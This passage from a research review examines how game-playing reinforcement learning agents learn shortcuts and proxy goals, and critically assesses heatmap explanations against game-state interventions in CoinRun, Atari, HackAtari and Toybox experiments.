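- The team had used the new levels both to choose the features and to compute the attribution. The coin feature might still have had some attribution, just too little for the method to select it. Choosing the features on ordinary levels and computing attribution on the new ones would show whether this was so.
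- If the coin feature did lose attribution, either the layers below had stopped activating it or the layers above had stopped using it. These are different failures, and probably both played a part.
- Dataset examples show only the most extreme cases. A feature that gives coins a small weight may have coins in most of its examples, just as the feature labelled "Buzzsaw obstacle or platform" often responded to platforms with no buzzsaw near.

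Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's value estimates on 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no significant difference at any stage. Gradient heatmaps of the value estimate highlighted the end wall at least as strongly as the coin. The researchers note that the heatmaps alone could not rule out a small effect of the coin.

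They then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, so an agent that followed its critic would have stopped there or turned back. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it walked through and kept going right. The critic had learned something like "be at the wall" and the actor something like "move right". So even a perfect heatmap of the value estimate would have wrongly explained where this agent was heading.

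### Distinctions that never mattered

In ordinary CoinRun, running right always leads to the coin, so the network need not represent the difference between "get the coin", "get to the wall" and "keep moving right", however many levels it trains on. Langosco and colleagues say that Procgen's variety is not enough here and that "diversity of a different sort" is needed.

This fits the diversity hypothesis quite well, but it makes an interpretable feature less useful. Someone who labels a feature "coin" has looked at patches in which every coin lies next to a wall at the end of a level. Those patches can't show whether the feature would work the same way, or feed into the same behaviour, elsewhere.

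The amount of variation needed differs by game. In CoinRun, varying 2% of levels made a large difference. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a top-right region, which they enlarged step by step. The agents got better at finding cheese elsewhere, but they kept using its usual location as a cue until the region was quite large.

Colour and shape can be confounded in the same way. Langosco and colleagues trained a maze agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained more than 1,000 agents on a smaller version of the maze and attributed this apparent preference for colour over shape to the network's input. The network receives separate red, green and blue images, and yellow is bright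 in both the red and green ones, so an agent can find the yellow line in either.

An agent's choice between the yellow gem and the red line seems to depend on its random seed, which sets the initial weights and the training levels. The researchers trained 100 agents that differed only in their seed, then had them choose between a red line and a green one. The group split roughly evenly, and many agents had no strong preference. An agent that has learned to look for red will choose a yellow gem over a green line, because it can't see the green line against a black background. The preference between red and green explained about 56% of the variance in the original choice between the gem and the red line, so other factors influenced some agents. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the gem, as if it had learned about shape.

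An interpretation of how one trained agent recognizes its goal may be correct for that agent but not for the next one trained by the same procedure. The experiment that varied the number of training levels used only two runs per condition.

### Other evidence for and against

Few studies test the hypothesis directly, and most of the relevant results come from studies with other aims. *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2019) compared agents that control a simulated robot arm. Some trained with the simulator's standard graphics, while others trained with graphics in which the colours and textures of everything except the target changed at random at every time step.

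Random graphics gave the agents filters with larger weights and more spatial structure. Dai and colleagues measured this structure automatically by splitting each filter into spatial waves, calculating the share of the filter's power in each wave, and taking the entropy of the shares. A filter with its power spread evenly over four waves has an entropy of ln 4, or 1.39, while one with 97% of its power in a single wave has an entropy of about 0.17. Regular stripes therefore have lower entropy than noise. However, the measure misses filters that respond to one small spot, and a person can't necessarily explain a regular filter.

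The same agents also had similar activations for the same task under different graphics, which supports the claim that variation leads to general features. However, with one of the two robot arms, agents with only camera input did worse on the simulator's plain graphics than on the random graphics they had trained with, so they had in some sense overfitted to randomness.

*Robust Visual Domain Randomization for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) is evidence against a simple version of the "if" half. An agent trained on a mixture of very dark and very light backgrounds learned different representations for the two. On a t-SNE map, its activations for the same game states formed separate groups according to the background, while those of a regularized version of the agent grouped together. Distances on t-SNE maps mean little, but a clean split by background is hard to explain as an artifact of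 the method. A network can evidently handle varied data by learning a separate solution for each kind.

The most direct evidence against the claim that varied training levels produce interpretable features comes from CoinRun. Filan (2024), in *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, trained networks to predict the game's reward from two consecutive frames, using about a million steps of play from 9,925 games. The networks' error on held-out data was about 0.04, compared with 0.92 for always guessing the average. Linear probes on the hidden layers found no accurate representation of the distance between the character and the coin, though one would expect the networks to represent it because the reward depends on the character reaching the coin.

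Filan then edited frames in which the character reaches the coin and the true reward is 10.

| Input | Predicted reward, 15 passes through the data | Predicted reward, 40 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Original frames | 9.7 | 9.7 |
| Character and coin shifted to the left | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| Coin above the character, which jumps to it | 0.15 | 0.3 |
| The same random noise in both frames | 9.9 | 70.5 |

The networks had learned something that works on ordinary levels, but it was not the distance to the coin, and Filan's visualizations did not show what it was. A defender of the hypothesis can answer that the coin always lay at the end of the level, so the arrangement of character and coin hardly varied. The networks were also reward predictors, not agents, and were much larger than the CoinRun agent's network. This answer is reasonable, but if "diverse enough" can always be redefined after a failure,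 no result will count against the hypothesis.

### What a decisive test would need

To test the hypothesis, an experimenter would have to choose a level of abstraction in advance and vary only that, keeping the number of game levels fixed. In CoinRun, one could randomize the coin's position for one set of agents, the strength of gravity or the behaviour of enemies for another, and the graphics for a third. The hypothesis predicts that interpretable features will appear in each set only at the level of abstraction that was varied. The CoinRun researchers tried varying the graphics, but this did not improve their generated images, which suggests that the agent must also be unable to use a shortcut to get around the variation.

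Interpretability would have to be measured automatically, or at least blind. The game's memory contains the position of every object, so a program could check how well each feature's activity predicts where the buzzsaws are, on levels the agent has never seen and with the usual correlations between objects broken. The same score for an untrained network would give a baseline. If a feature passes, researchers could write down the type of failure they predict, then apply the weight edit used for buzzsaws. The study would need many random seeds, given how much the maze agents differed.

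Some of the agents needed to test the hypothesis are easy to train. They differ only in the share of training levels where the coin is moved, which can be 0%, 2% or more. The hypothesis predicts that as this share rises, it will become easier to find a coin detector that works away from the wall.

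## Shortcuts and spurious cues found with heatmaps

An agent that runs to the end wall in CoinRun and ignores a moved coin has learned a shortcut. It relies on a cue that accompanies the reward in training but isn't what the designers intended it to use. Researchers also call this a "Clever Hans" effect, after a horse that seemed to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans was responding to his questioners' facial expressions and failed when he couldn't see their faces.

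The score in the training game can't reveal a shortcut, because the shortcut works there. A heatmap might, if it is bright over something that shouldn't matter to the agent. Some suspected shortcuts were never tested beyond the heatmap, while others were tested in experiments that changed the suspected cue.

### A planted cue

Greydanus and colleagues tested their blur heatmaps on a shortcut they had built. They added a row of "hint pixels" to the top of every frame, with one box per action, and used the boxes' brightness to mark the action to which a strong expert agent gave the highest probability. They then trained new agents to predict the expert's policy from these frames, which an agent could do by using the hint. A control group was trained the same way but with random hints, so it had to use the game itself.

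After three million frames, all the agents scored at or above human level, and the researchers could not tell the overfit agents from the others by watching them play. The heatmaps differed clearly in all three games. The overfit agents' heatmaps were bright at the hint pixels, though in some frames also at the ball.

This validates the method for only one kind of cue. The hints never moved, and their small size and sharp edges suit the blur method.

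The researchers also knew what to look for. The boxes have no function in Pong, so a bright spot there is suspicious. Almost everything else on the screen has a function, so a person who sees the opponent's paddle highlighted has to judge whether the agent uses it for a good reason. The experiment shows that a map can reveal a known cue, but not that an agent with a reasonable-looking map has no shortcut.

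The researchers could easily have run a further test by making the hint point to a bad action. If the overfit agent had followed it, they would have shown that the hint determines the action as well as affecting the logits.

### Cues found by inspection

Zahavy and colleagues suspected that DQN relies on the displayed score. A full game of Breakout has two walls of bricks worth 448 points each, and only the score distinguishes the second wall from the first. The best agents of the time scored about 450 of the 896 possible points, roughly what an agent would earn by clearing only the first wall. Gradient heatmaps of the value estimate highlighted the score digits in several games. The researchers concluded that DQN bases its estimates on the score, which could prevent it from treating the second wall like the first.

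They suggested training an agent without the score pixels but didn't do so. Their t-SNE map of Breakout offers another explanation. It showed the agent getting stuck when few bricks were left, and an agent that rarely finishes the first wall would also score little more than 448. A gradient shows only that a tiny change in the digits would alter the value estimate. Atrey and colleagues later changed the score itself in another game, Amidar.

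Greydanus and colleagues also used heatmaps to look for the flaws of agents that never reached human level:

- In Ms. Pac-Man, the maps of several partly trained agents were bright along corridors but not at the ghosts or at Ms. Pac-Man. She empties the corridors as she eats, so the researchers thought the agents used them to infer her position.
- In Frostbite, where the player leaps between floating blocks of ice, the map was bright at the goal at the top of the screen instead of at the next block.
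- In Enduro, it was bright at the distant mountains instead of at the car ahead.

The Ms. Pac-Man maps led the researchers to check the reward, and they noticed that the agent lost nothing when a ghost caught it. That explains the neglect of the ghosts better than the heatmap does, and it is true whether or not the agents were tracking corridors. The Enduro interpretation is less certain. Wang and colleagues' value map for a different Enduro agent was also bright near the horizon, where new cars appear, so a bright area there isn't necessarily a distraction.

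Lapuschkin and colleagues describe an agent that plays Atari's Video Pinball better than people do. It brings the ball close to a high-scoring switch without using the flippers, then nudges the table so that the ball rolls over the switch repeatedly. A real machine would soon tilt and end the turn, but the agent stays within the game's programmed limit on nudging. This shortcut exploits a rule of the game and need not involve a spurious cue. A heatmap that highlights the ball and the switch would look normal, because both matter to any good player. The shortcut can be seen in an ordinary video by following the ball's path.

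Their relevance maps of Breakout agents during training show how the agents come to use tunnelling, which is a legitimate strategy and not a shortcut. According to Beylier and colleagues, they also linked the emergence of this strategy to the depth of the network and the size of the replay memory.

### Observational overfitting

*Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (Song et al., 2019) gives a general account of how agents come to rely on irrelevant parts of the screen. Observational overfitting occurs when an agent overfits to properties of its observations that have nothing to do with how the game works. *Local Feature Swapping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) summarizes the framework as one in which all levels share the same underlying states. Each level turns a state into an observation by combining useful features with decorative ones, and only the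 decorative features change between levels.

An invented example shows how the problem arises. Suppose the correct action is a number equal to the ball's position $x$, and the agent computes

$$a = w_1 x + w_2 d$$

where $d$ is the position of a cloud in the background. In the only training level, the cloud happens to move with the ball, so $d = x$, and any weights that add up to 1 give perfect play. Both weights always have the same gradient, so training changes them by equal amounts. If they start at random values of 0.1 and 0.3, each rises by 0.3, and they end at 0.4 and 0.6. In a new level where the cloud moves the opposite way, $d = -x$ and the agent's action is $0.4x - 0.6x = -0.2x$, which has the wrong sign.

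Song and colleagues proved a result of this kind for a one-step linear quadratic regulator, a control problem with linear dynamics and a quadratic cost. If the policy's weights are initialized from a normal distribution and gradient descent minimizes the training cost, there must be a gap between training and test performance. They also studied the effect in neural networks on standard control tasks.

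A gradient heatmap would reveal the flaw in the example, because the derivative is 0.6 for the cloud and only 0.4 for the ball. But the map can't show that the cloud is decoration, because the cloud is as useful as the ball in the training level and the difference appears only in other levels. The reader therefore needs to know which features stay useful across levels.

### Relevance by object, throughout training

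Beylier and colleagues took more trouble to check their heatmaps than any of the studies above. They call their list of relevance shares for the labelled objects a hierarchical attention profile. The share of object $o$ is

$$h(o) = \frac{1}{|X|} \sum_{x \in X} \sum_{k \in S} R_k(x)\, R_o^{(k)}(x)$$

where $X$ is the set of frames, $S$ is the smallest set of units in the last hidden layer that carries 90% of the relevance, $R_k$ is the relevance of unit $k$, and $R_o^{(k)}$ is the relevance that unit $k$ passes to the object's pixels. If one unit has a relevance of 0.7 and passes 80% of it to the bricks, and another has 0.3 and passes on 10%, the bricks' share is 0.56 + 0.03 = 0.59.

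The researchers measured every agent at every stage of training on the same 50 inputs, each a stack of four frames. They collected the frames from ten untrained and ten trained A2C agents, and kept only those in which all the labelled objects were visible and none overlapped. Because the inputs stay the same, any change in the profile comes from the network's weights. The frames may be unfamiliar to a DQN agent, which plays differently from A2C, so the researchers repeated the Breakout analysis with newly generated frames at each measurement. Some percentages changed, but DQN and QR-DQN still depended heavily on the bricks.

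The study compared groups of agents instead of single agents, using ten for each of four algorithms. On a scale where 0 means that profiles from different algorithms are as alike as profiles from the same one, and 1 means complete separation, the four games scored between 0.80 (Pong) and 0.93 (Ms. Pac-Man). The algorithms also differed in settings such as the learning rate, so the learning rule alone may not explain the separation.

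In Breakout, the bricks' share ended near 60% for DQN and QR-DQN and near 20% for A2C and PPO. Only DQN and QR-DQN collapsed in the recolouring test, which was well controlled. The researchers ran it on all 40 agents after every million training steps, over ten games each time. For comparison, they also changed a similar number of pixels in the score display and the wall above it. This had no measurable effect, which is some evidence against Zahavy and colleagues' suspicion about the score. However, that suspicion concerns the second wall of bricks, and these agents averaged at most about 400 points, so they mostly played the first.

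The researchers then tested the supposed cause of the difference, the store of past moves, by training new agents with stores of between 100 and a million moves. A small store holds only recent moves, which makes training more like that of A2C and PPO. The bricks' share was as high as about 60% with large stores and closer to 25% with small ones, and the DQN agents with small stores coped better with recoloured bricks. The effect was weaker for QR-DQN, and there were only three agents per setting. Still, this is stronger evidence than the original comparison, because the researchers varied one factor and saw both the heatmap and the behaviour change.

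#### Two balls in Pong

A second test used a custom version of Pong with three sets of rules. The first had one ball. The second added another ball that earned no points. In the third, the agent gained a point each time it hit the second ball and lost one each time it missed, while the first ball worked as usual.

| Version | Ball with the most relevance | Ball the agent hit most often |
|---|---|---|
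| Second ball worth nothing | First | First |
| Second ball rewarded at every hit | Second | Second |

The profiles come from 50 agents per version. To measure behaviour, the researchers gave 20 agents per version 100 trials in which they could reach either ball but not both. The agreement between heatmaps and behaviour is only modest evidence for the heatmaps, since we would expect an agent to chase the ball that gives reward most reliably whatever its heatmap shows. It is more informative that agents in the second version kept some relevance on the worthless ball and still went for it in some trials, which their scores would not have revealed.

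New agents trained with the balls' colours swapped had the same preferences. The swap changed the network's input only slightly, because the network receives greyscale images, in which the white and yellow balls differ by about 10 levels out of 255.

#### Other heatmap methods and the labels

Beylier and colleagues repeated their analyses with plain gradients, SmoothGrad and the blur method. All three showed a high share of relevance in the bricks for DQN and QR-DQN, and the preferred ball in each version of Pong, though the absolute percentages varied. SmoothGrad gave the bricks a larger share in the A2C and PPO agents than the other methods, perhaps because its noisier maps spread relevance from the ball and the score into the wall.

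In the custom Pong, the three alternatives to LRP put more than 60% of their relevance on the background, while LRP put most of it on objects. The researchers count this in favour of LRP. The focus on objects makes the numbers easier to interpret, but LRP's sharper maps aren't necessarily more faithful to what the agent computes.

The profile also depends on which objects the researchers label. Anything without a label gets no share, and distances and speeds are hard to label. An object's share also depends on its size. When the researchers doubled the size of the ball, its share was substantially higher even in an untrained network, so that part of the percentage reflects the measurement and not a strategy.

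### Altering the game without a heatmap

Researchers can also change the game directly instead of using a heatmap. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) provides 50 variations of 16 Atari games. The games' source code was not available, so it overwrites values in the console's memory while the game runs. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, setting the ten memory cells that hold the cars' colours to zero makes every car black. Changing the position of the opponent's paddle in Pong is harder, because the game stores it in two places and immediately overwrites any change to one of them.

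They trained PPO agents on the original games and tested them on the variations without further training. For comparison, they trained other agents on the variations and asked at least three people per game to play both versions.

| Game and change | PPO, original → altered | PPO trained on the altered game | People, original → altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still after returning the ball | 16.0 → −12.6 | 18.1 | −13.7 → −12.2 |
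| Freeway: all cars the same colour | 31.4 → 24.6 | 32.7 | 21.7 → 29.3 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 2,312 → 456 | 2,228 | 4,592 → 6,149 |
| Space Invaders: no shields | 724 → 496 | 1,181 | 640 → 726 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 1,838 → 0 | 0 | 2,344 → 12,200 |
| Boxing: player can punch with only one arm | 90.9 → 1.9 | 82.2 | 0.6 → −12.8 |

Pong is the clearest example of a shortcut. The built-in opponent moves up when the ball is above its paddle and down when the ball is below, so its height is a good guide to the ball's height. In the altered game, the opponent stops moving while the ball travels towards the agent. The ball moves as before, so an agent that followed it should do at least as well. But the agent lost heavily, which strongly suggests that it used the opponent's paddle to locate the ball. Some of the same researchers had already discovered this habit while building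 agents that act on named concepts, a design that let a person correct it.

When an agent uses the opponent's paddle as a stand-in for the ball, heatmaps highlight the ball and both paddles, so the agent appears to use all the relevant objects. The heatmaps correctly show that the opponent's paddle affects the agent's choice, but not that the agent uses it to infer where the ball is. The same substitute was available in Beylier and colleagues' version of Pong, where the opponent always moves to the height of the first ball, so some of the relevance assigned to the opponent there may concern the ball.

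Greydanus and colleagues concluded from their Pong maps that the agent was overfitted to its opponent. The frozen-opponent test supports a similar conclusion for a different agent, although the Greydanus maps did not highlight the opponent's paddle while the ball approached.

The Freeway result shows that the agent depends on colour, although it still did about as well as the human players. The drop in performance in Ms. Pac-Man suggests that the agent memorized a route, as Delfosse and colleagues conclude, but a new maze changes so much of the screen that it is hard to say which change caused the drop.

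In Kangaroo, as with the pinball agent, the problem lies in what the game rewards, and no part of the screen misled the agent. The player is a mother kangaroo climbing towards her joey, and the agent scored zero once the enemies were gone. Agents trained without enemies also scored zero. Delfosse and colleagues found that punching monkeys brings 4.5 times as many points as rescuing the joey. The original agent had learned to punch monkeys, so without them it had no source of points.

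These tests find some shortcuts that a heatmap would leave ambiguous, but, as with the hint pixels, someone has to think of the cue first. Heatmaps help with this. In Breakout, the bricks' colour was tested because the bricks had a large share of the relevance.

### Simplified games

A fall in score doesn't prove that an agent took a shortcut, because the altered game may be harder. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) therefore concentrates on changes that should make a game easier or leave its difficulty the same. By then HackAtari had more than 224 variations of over 33 games. In one, the cars in Freeway don't move. In another, the shields in Space Invaders are shifted sideways by one or three pixels, which people often don't notice.

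They measured the change in performance relative to random play:

$$PC = \frac{(M_{\text{altered}} - R_{\text{altered}}) - (M_{\text{original}} - R_{\text{original}})}{|M_{\text{original}} - R_{\text{original}}|}$$

where $M$ is the player's score and $R$ the score of random moves. With the Pong scores from 2024, and −20.1 for random play in both versions, the PPO agent's advantage over random play falls from 36.1 points to 7.5, a change of −79%. For the human players, the advantage rises from 6.4 to 7.9, or +23%.

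About 130 people took part (the paper gives both 128 and 134). Each practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it for 15 minutes and an altered version for another 15. Their scores were higher on the altered version in 13 of the 15 games, drastically so in 11. They fell slightly in Bank Heist and clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze had changed. The researchers suggest that the Ms. Pac-Man players were tired, or that they too had learned a safe path that didn't work in the new maze. Agents trained with IMPALA, the most robust of the pixel-based algorithms, lost more than half their performance in 10 of the 15 games, and agents trained with the other pixel-based algorithms generally did worse.

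Given the human comparison, the agents' failures are hard to attribute to difficulty. However, the researchers chose these 15 variations partly because most agents did badly on them, so we can't infer from "10 of 15" how common such failures are. A test with about 30 variations of 17 games avoids some of this bias, and every type of agent lost performance there too. But IMPALA's average on the altered games was still above that of expert human players, so a large drop from an agent's original score doesn't always mean it plays badly.

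The paper's conclusion that agents consistently rely on shortcuts is also stronger than the evidence supports. A lower score after a change shows that the agent's policy depended on something that changed. In Pong, the researchers can identify the cue and explain why it worked in training. For many other variations they can't, and an agent may fail just because it never saw a screen like that in training.

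They also tested agents that receive a list of objects and their properties instead of pixels. Colour changes hardly affected these agents, and one type, which chooses actions with decision trees, lost less than 30% in 9 of the 15 games. Most gameplay changes still caused large losses. In Pong, the list includes the position of the opponent's paddle, and earlier work had found that such agents also learn to follow it.

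## Testing heatmap explanations by changing the game state

Changing a game can expose a shortcut without any heatmap, and it can also test a conclusion drawn from one. Atrey and colleagues (ICLR 2020) surveyed the literature, found that hardly anyone ran such tests, and developed a method for them.

### Forty-six claims, three tested

The survey covered 90 papers citing the work that introduced gradient maps, blur maps, object masking or attention layers for game-playing agents. Eleven of them used heatmaps to support claims about an agent's behaviour, with 46 claims in total.

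| Kind of heatmap | Claims about what the agent focuses on | Claims that also explain its behaviour | Claims with further evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 21 | 19 | 0 |
| Blur | 11 | 9 | 1 |
| Object masking | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Attention | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Total | 46 | 40 | 3 |

Two of the three tested claims come from Annasamy and Sycara's experiments with altered screens. The third, from Rupprecht and colleagues, is that their Seaquest agent had not learned to resurface.

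Later writers often quote the resulting 7%, but it is a rough figure. Yang and colleagues supplied 17 of the 46 claims, so one paper strongly affects the percentage. Two of the 11 papers tested a claim. The list also leaves out two experiments that arguably belong on it, Greydanus and colleagues' hint pixels and the fish that Mott and colleagues pasted into Seaquest. Adding both would give five tested claims out of 48, which is still very few.

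Some of the claims could not have been tested as written. Zahavy and colleagues wrote that their Seaquest agent had noticed a diver, but that the diver was "misunderstood as an enemy and being shot at". Atrey and colleagues ask what observation could show that an agent had not misunderstood something. In Enduro, the bright area moved from the cars to the countdown when only 13 cars remained to overtake, so Yang and colleagues wrote that their agent "celebrates in advance".

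Both remarks suggest related claims that can be tested. If the agent treats divers as enemies, replacing the diver with an enemy at the same spot should leave its action unchanged. If the countdown changes how the agent drives, setting it to 13 early in the race should change the driving. Neither group ran such a test, which would have been laborious with the emulators of the time.

Atrey and colleagues suspect that the habit comes from how people learn video games. Players sort what they see into objects and guess how the objects affect one another, so a researcher who sees a highlighted ball and a highlighted gap in the wall is already inclined to think the agent is aiming.

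### Changing pixels and changing the game

To explain what goes wrong, they drew the agent and the game as a causal diagram. The game's state determines the pixels, the pixels determine the logits, the logits determine the action, and the action helps determine the next state. Call the state $s$, the program that draws the screen $F$, and the network $f$. In ordinary play the network computes $f(F(s))$. A blur or a mask $M$ acts on the finished picture, while a game-state intervention replaces the state with another state $s'$ and lets the game draw it:

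$$\text{heatmap: } f(M(F(s))) \qquad\qquad \text{game-state intervention: } f(F(s'))$$

When an experimenter edits the pixels directly, they no longer come only from the game state, as they did during training. The result may be an image that $F$ cannot produce, and the game state stays the same. For example, if the experimenter paints over a brick in Breakout, the ball still bounces off it. If the experimenter deletes the brick from the game state instead, the ball flies through the gap, and the following frames are consistent with the change.

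Atrey and colleagues sort interventions by what they alter. The last column of the table gives their examples.

| Intervention | Pixels | Game state | Concept being studied | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Changes | Stays | Stays | Adding noise too faint for a person to notice |
| Semantics-preserving | Changes | Changes | Stays | Reflecting the scene across a line of symmetry |
| Fat-hand | Changes | Changes | Changes | Teleporting the player to a new position |

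"Fat-hand" is a term from causal modelling for an intervention that is meant to change one thing but unintentionally changes others too. Gradient maps and blurs are distortions. Masking a whole object could fall into either of the other classes.

An intervention's class depends on the concept the experimenter is studying. Suppose we reflect only the brick wall in Breakout, so that a gap on the left moves to the right. The concept "there is a tunnel" still holds, but "there is a tunnel near the ball" may not, because the ball stays where it was. If it doesn't, the reflection is a fat-hand intervention for anyone studying that second concept.

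### Toybox

The game state is hard to edit in the Arcade Learning Environment, which runs the original cartridges and stores the state as 128 bytes of unlabelled memory. Foley, Tosch and colleagues (2018) therefore rewrote the games in *ToyBox*, storing the state as named values such as the position of the ball or the list of remaining bricks. An experimenter can pause a game, export and edit its state, and resume play from there.

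A year later the suite had three games, Breakout, Amidar and Space Invaders, and Tosch, Clary and colleagues (2019) compared them with the originals in *Toybox*. On a laptop, their Breakout ran at about 230,000 frames per second, against 52,000 for the emulated one, though the usual Python interface slowed both to a few thousand. They couldn't make exact copies without the original source code, so they compared scores instead. They trained 30 agents per game, ten for each of three algorithms, and found roughly the same ranking in both versions. The exception was Space Invaders, where the scores aren't comparable because Toybox has only the first level.

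Atrey and colleagues supplied the other thing a test needs, a claim that could turn out to be false. They recommend writing every interpretation of a heatmap in one form:

> {concepts *X*} are salient ⟹ the agent has learned {representation *R*}, resulting in {behaviour *B*}

In the Breakout example, *X* is the bricks, *R* is recognizing a partly finished tunnel, and *B* is moving the paddle to send the ball there. The trained weights are fixed, so if the agent has learned *R*, a semantics-preserving change to the game should leave *X* about as bright in the heatmap as before. The researchers measured the average brightness in a box around each object, using object positions from Toybox.

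They applied this to A2C agents playing Breakout and Amidar, with DQN's three convolutional layers and default settings, trained for 40 million steps. For each test they computed gradient, blur and object-masking maps. They call the choice of agent arbitrary because they wanted to demonstrate a method, and they warn that repeated interventions would not work well on agents with memory. Greydanus and colleagues' agents have an LSTM, so the tests bear on the kind of claims Greydanus and colleagues made but not directly on those agents.

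### Moving the Breakout wall

Greydanus and colleagues had interpreted a bright patch of wall on a saliency map as a sign of a tunnelling mode, and readers can easily conclude from such a map that the agent aims at tunnels. Atrey and colleagues took a frame with a bright gap in the bricks and reflected the wall, then reflected the wall together with the ball and paddle. In other frames, they slid the bricks sideways.

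The brightness weakened as the wall moved left and strengthened as the wall moved right, where the paddle stood, so it did not follow the gap. To check whether the paddle was responsible, the researchers also moved it and the ball to the far left, but the pattern was still not symmetric. They concluded that location confounds the link between tunnels and brightness. The evidence consists of pictures and curves from a small number of frames, with no summary statistic.

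The test counts against the claim that the agent aims at tunnels wherever they are, but leaves open whether it aims at a tunnel in one particular place. Nothing in the network's design makes it treat mirrored screens alike, since a convolutional filter that detects a left edge doesn't detect a right one, and the dense layer has separate weights for every position on the grid. Training doesn't make it do so either, because an agent that always breaks through on the same side collects the reward without needing to recognize a tunnel on the other side. Atrey and colleagues limit their conclusion in the same way in a caption, where they write that the hypothesis fails for "all possible tunnels". *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2024) overstates the result by citing it as refuting the hypothesis that agents learn to aim at tunnels.

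The test has two further weaknesses. A true mirror image would also reverse the ball's horizontal velocity and the earlier frames in the network's input, but the paper mentions only the ball, the paddle and the bricks. More importantly, the claim is ultimately about the agent's behaviour, but the researchers examined only the heatmap and did not record where the agent sent the ball.

Foley and colleagues had done that in 2018 without using heatmaps. For every brick in the wall, they deleted the rest of its column, so that a single hit would complete a tunnel. They then timed how long the agent took to remove the brick over 30 trials, each with one life and four minutes of play. They tested two PPO agents. One was trained for 10 million steps and averaged 407 points, and the other was trained for 50 million and averaged 777.

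An agent that exploits tunnels should finish off any of these columns quickly, but the median times ranged from 17 to 400 steps. The less trained agent favoured the right side and the more trained agent favoured the centre column. Both kept hitting the ball to their usual places whatever the board looked like. Foley and colleagues rejected the tunnelling hypothesis and described the agents as good at making "one specific tunnel".

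This supports the local claim over the general one, though only for two agents. Even the local claim may overstate what the agent has learned. A player who always returns the ball to the centre column will eventually open a tunnel there without representing tunnels. Refilling the usual column mid-game and checking whether the agent changes where it hits the ball would help distinguish habit from aiming.

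### Changing Amidar's displayed score

In Amidar, which resembles Pac-Man, the player moves through a network of passages patrolled by enemies. The agent's heatmaps nearly always highlighted the player's yellow figure, as expected, but they often highlighted the displayed score just as brightly. Atrey and colleagues thought the agent might associate a rising score with reward, or might have used the game's determinism to build a lookup table from scores to actions. Stated in their template, the hypothesis was that the score is salient, the agent has learned to use it as a guide around the board, and the agent therefore follows similar paths from game to game.

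They changed the score in four ways and had the agent play 50 runs with each change. For the first 1,000 steps, they recorded the reward collected and the heatmap's brightness in a 25 × 15 box around the score. They then correlated the change in reward with the change in brightness, both relative to the unaltered game.

| Change to the score | Object masking | Blur | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 | −0.10 | not given |
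| Random number up to 200, replaced every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 | −0.02 | 0.281 |
| One number up to 200 for the whole game | 0.041 | −0.02 | 0.286 |
| Starts at 3,000 and falls at every step | 0.119 | −0.09 | 0.261 |

The agent's reward changed under all four interventions, usually because it died early, while the brightness of the score in the heatmap hardly changed. The correlations between the two changes are weak. At a coefficient of 0.274, the change in brightness accounts for about 7.5% of the variance in the change in reward, and at 0.041 it accounts for less than 0.2%. Atrey and colleagues conclude that heatmaps do not determine behaviour, since the agent played quite differently with nearly the same map.

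The text describes the object-masking correlations as insignificant for all but one intervention, but in the appendix only the fixed score (p = 0.20) fails to reach significance. The significant correlations still don't validate the heatmaps, because the reported p-values are what one would get by treating the 1,000 steps as independent observations. Consecutive steps of a game are far from independent, so the true significance is lower. The researchers also set the brightness to zero once the agent had died, which by itself correlates the two differences to some extent.

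A more basic objection is that a weak correlation is not evidence against the heatmap. If the agent uses the score as an index into a memorized route, the score matters equally whether it shows 57, 0 or 3,000. An accurate heatmap would then be equally bright in every case, while the agent would play badly because it was reading the wrong index. The researchers observed roughly this. The interventions confirmed that the heatmap had highlighted a cue that affects the agent's play, but the heatmap could not show how the agent uses that cue.

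The interventions don't show whether the agent reads the score as an index or is simply thrown off by unfamiliar digits, since it would die early in both cases. One test is to display the score from a different moment of a normal game. If the agent then makes the move that belongs to that moment, it is using the score as an index. The study also lacks a control that changes a similar number of pixels in something dark on the heatmap, so we can't tell how much of the harm to the agent's play any change to the screen would have caused.

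### Enemies near and far

In the heatmaps, enemies seemed to the researchers to light up as they came close to the player. The researchers hypothesized that the agent had learned to identify nearby enemies and so avoided them. They first tested this by observation, recording each enemy's brightness and its distance from the player (horizontal plus vertical) over 1,000 frames. Then they moved enemies closer and farther away and measured the brightness again. A negative correlation in the table means that closer enemies are brighter.

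| Enemy | Object masking, observed | Object masking, enemy moved | Blur, observed | Blur, enemy moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.036 | −0.001 | −0.204 | −0.126 |
| 2 | −0.298 | 0.039 | −0.191 | 0.132 |
| 3 | 0.119 | −0.022 | −0.283 | −0.008 |
| 4 | −0.275 | −0.028 | −0.320 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 0.047 | −0.063 | −0.217 | 0.032 |

The −0.298 for enemy 2 is almost certainly a misprint for −0.030, because the paper reports a p-value of 0.35, which with 1,000 frames is consistent only with −0.030.

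Atrey and colleagues say that there is clearly no correlation and that the impression was mistaken. This is a fair summary of the object-masking maps, where enemy 4 fits the hypothesis and enemy 3 contradicts it, but it is less fair to the blur maps, where all five enemies were somewhat brighter when close. The relationship is weak, explaining at most 10% of the variance, but the impression did have some basis in those maps.

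The blur results support interventions better than the paper's own argument does, because observation alone would have led to the wrong conclusion. In ordinary play, the enemies' brightness in the heatmap correlates with their distance. The correlation mostly disappears once the experimenter controls the distance, and only enemy 1 keeps some of it. So something else that varies with distance, perhaps the part of the maze or the stage of the game, probably makes the enemies bright.

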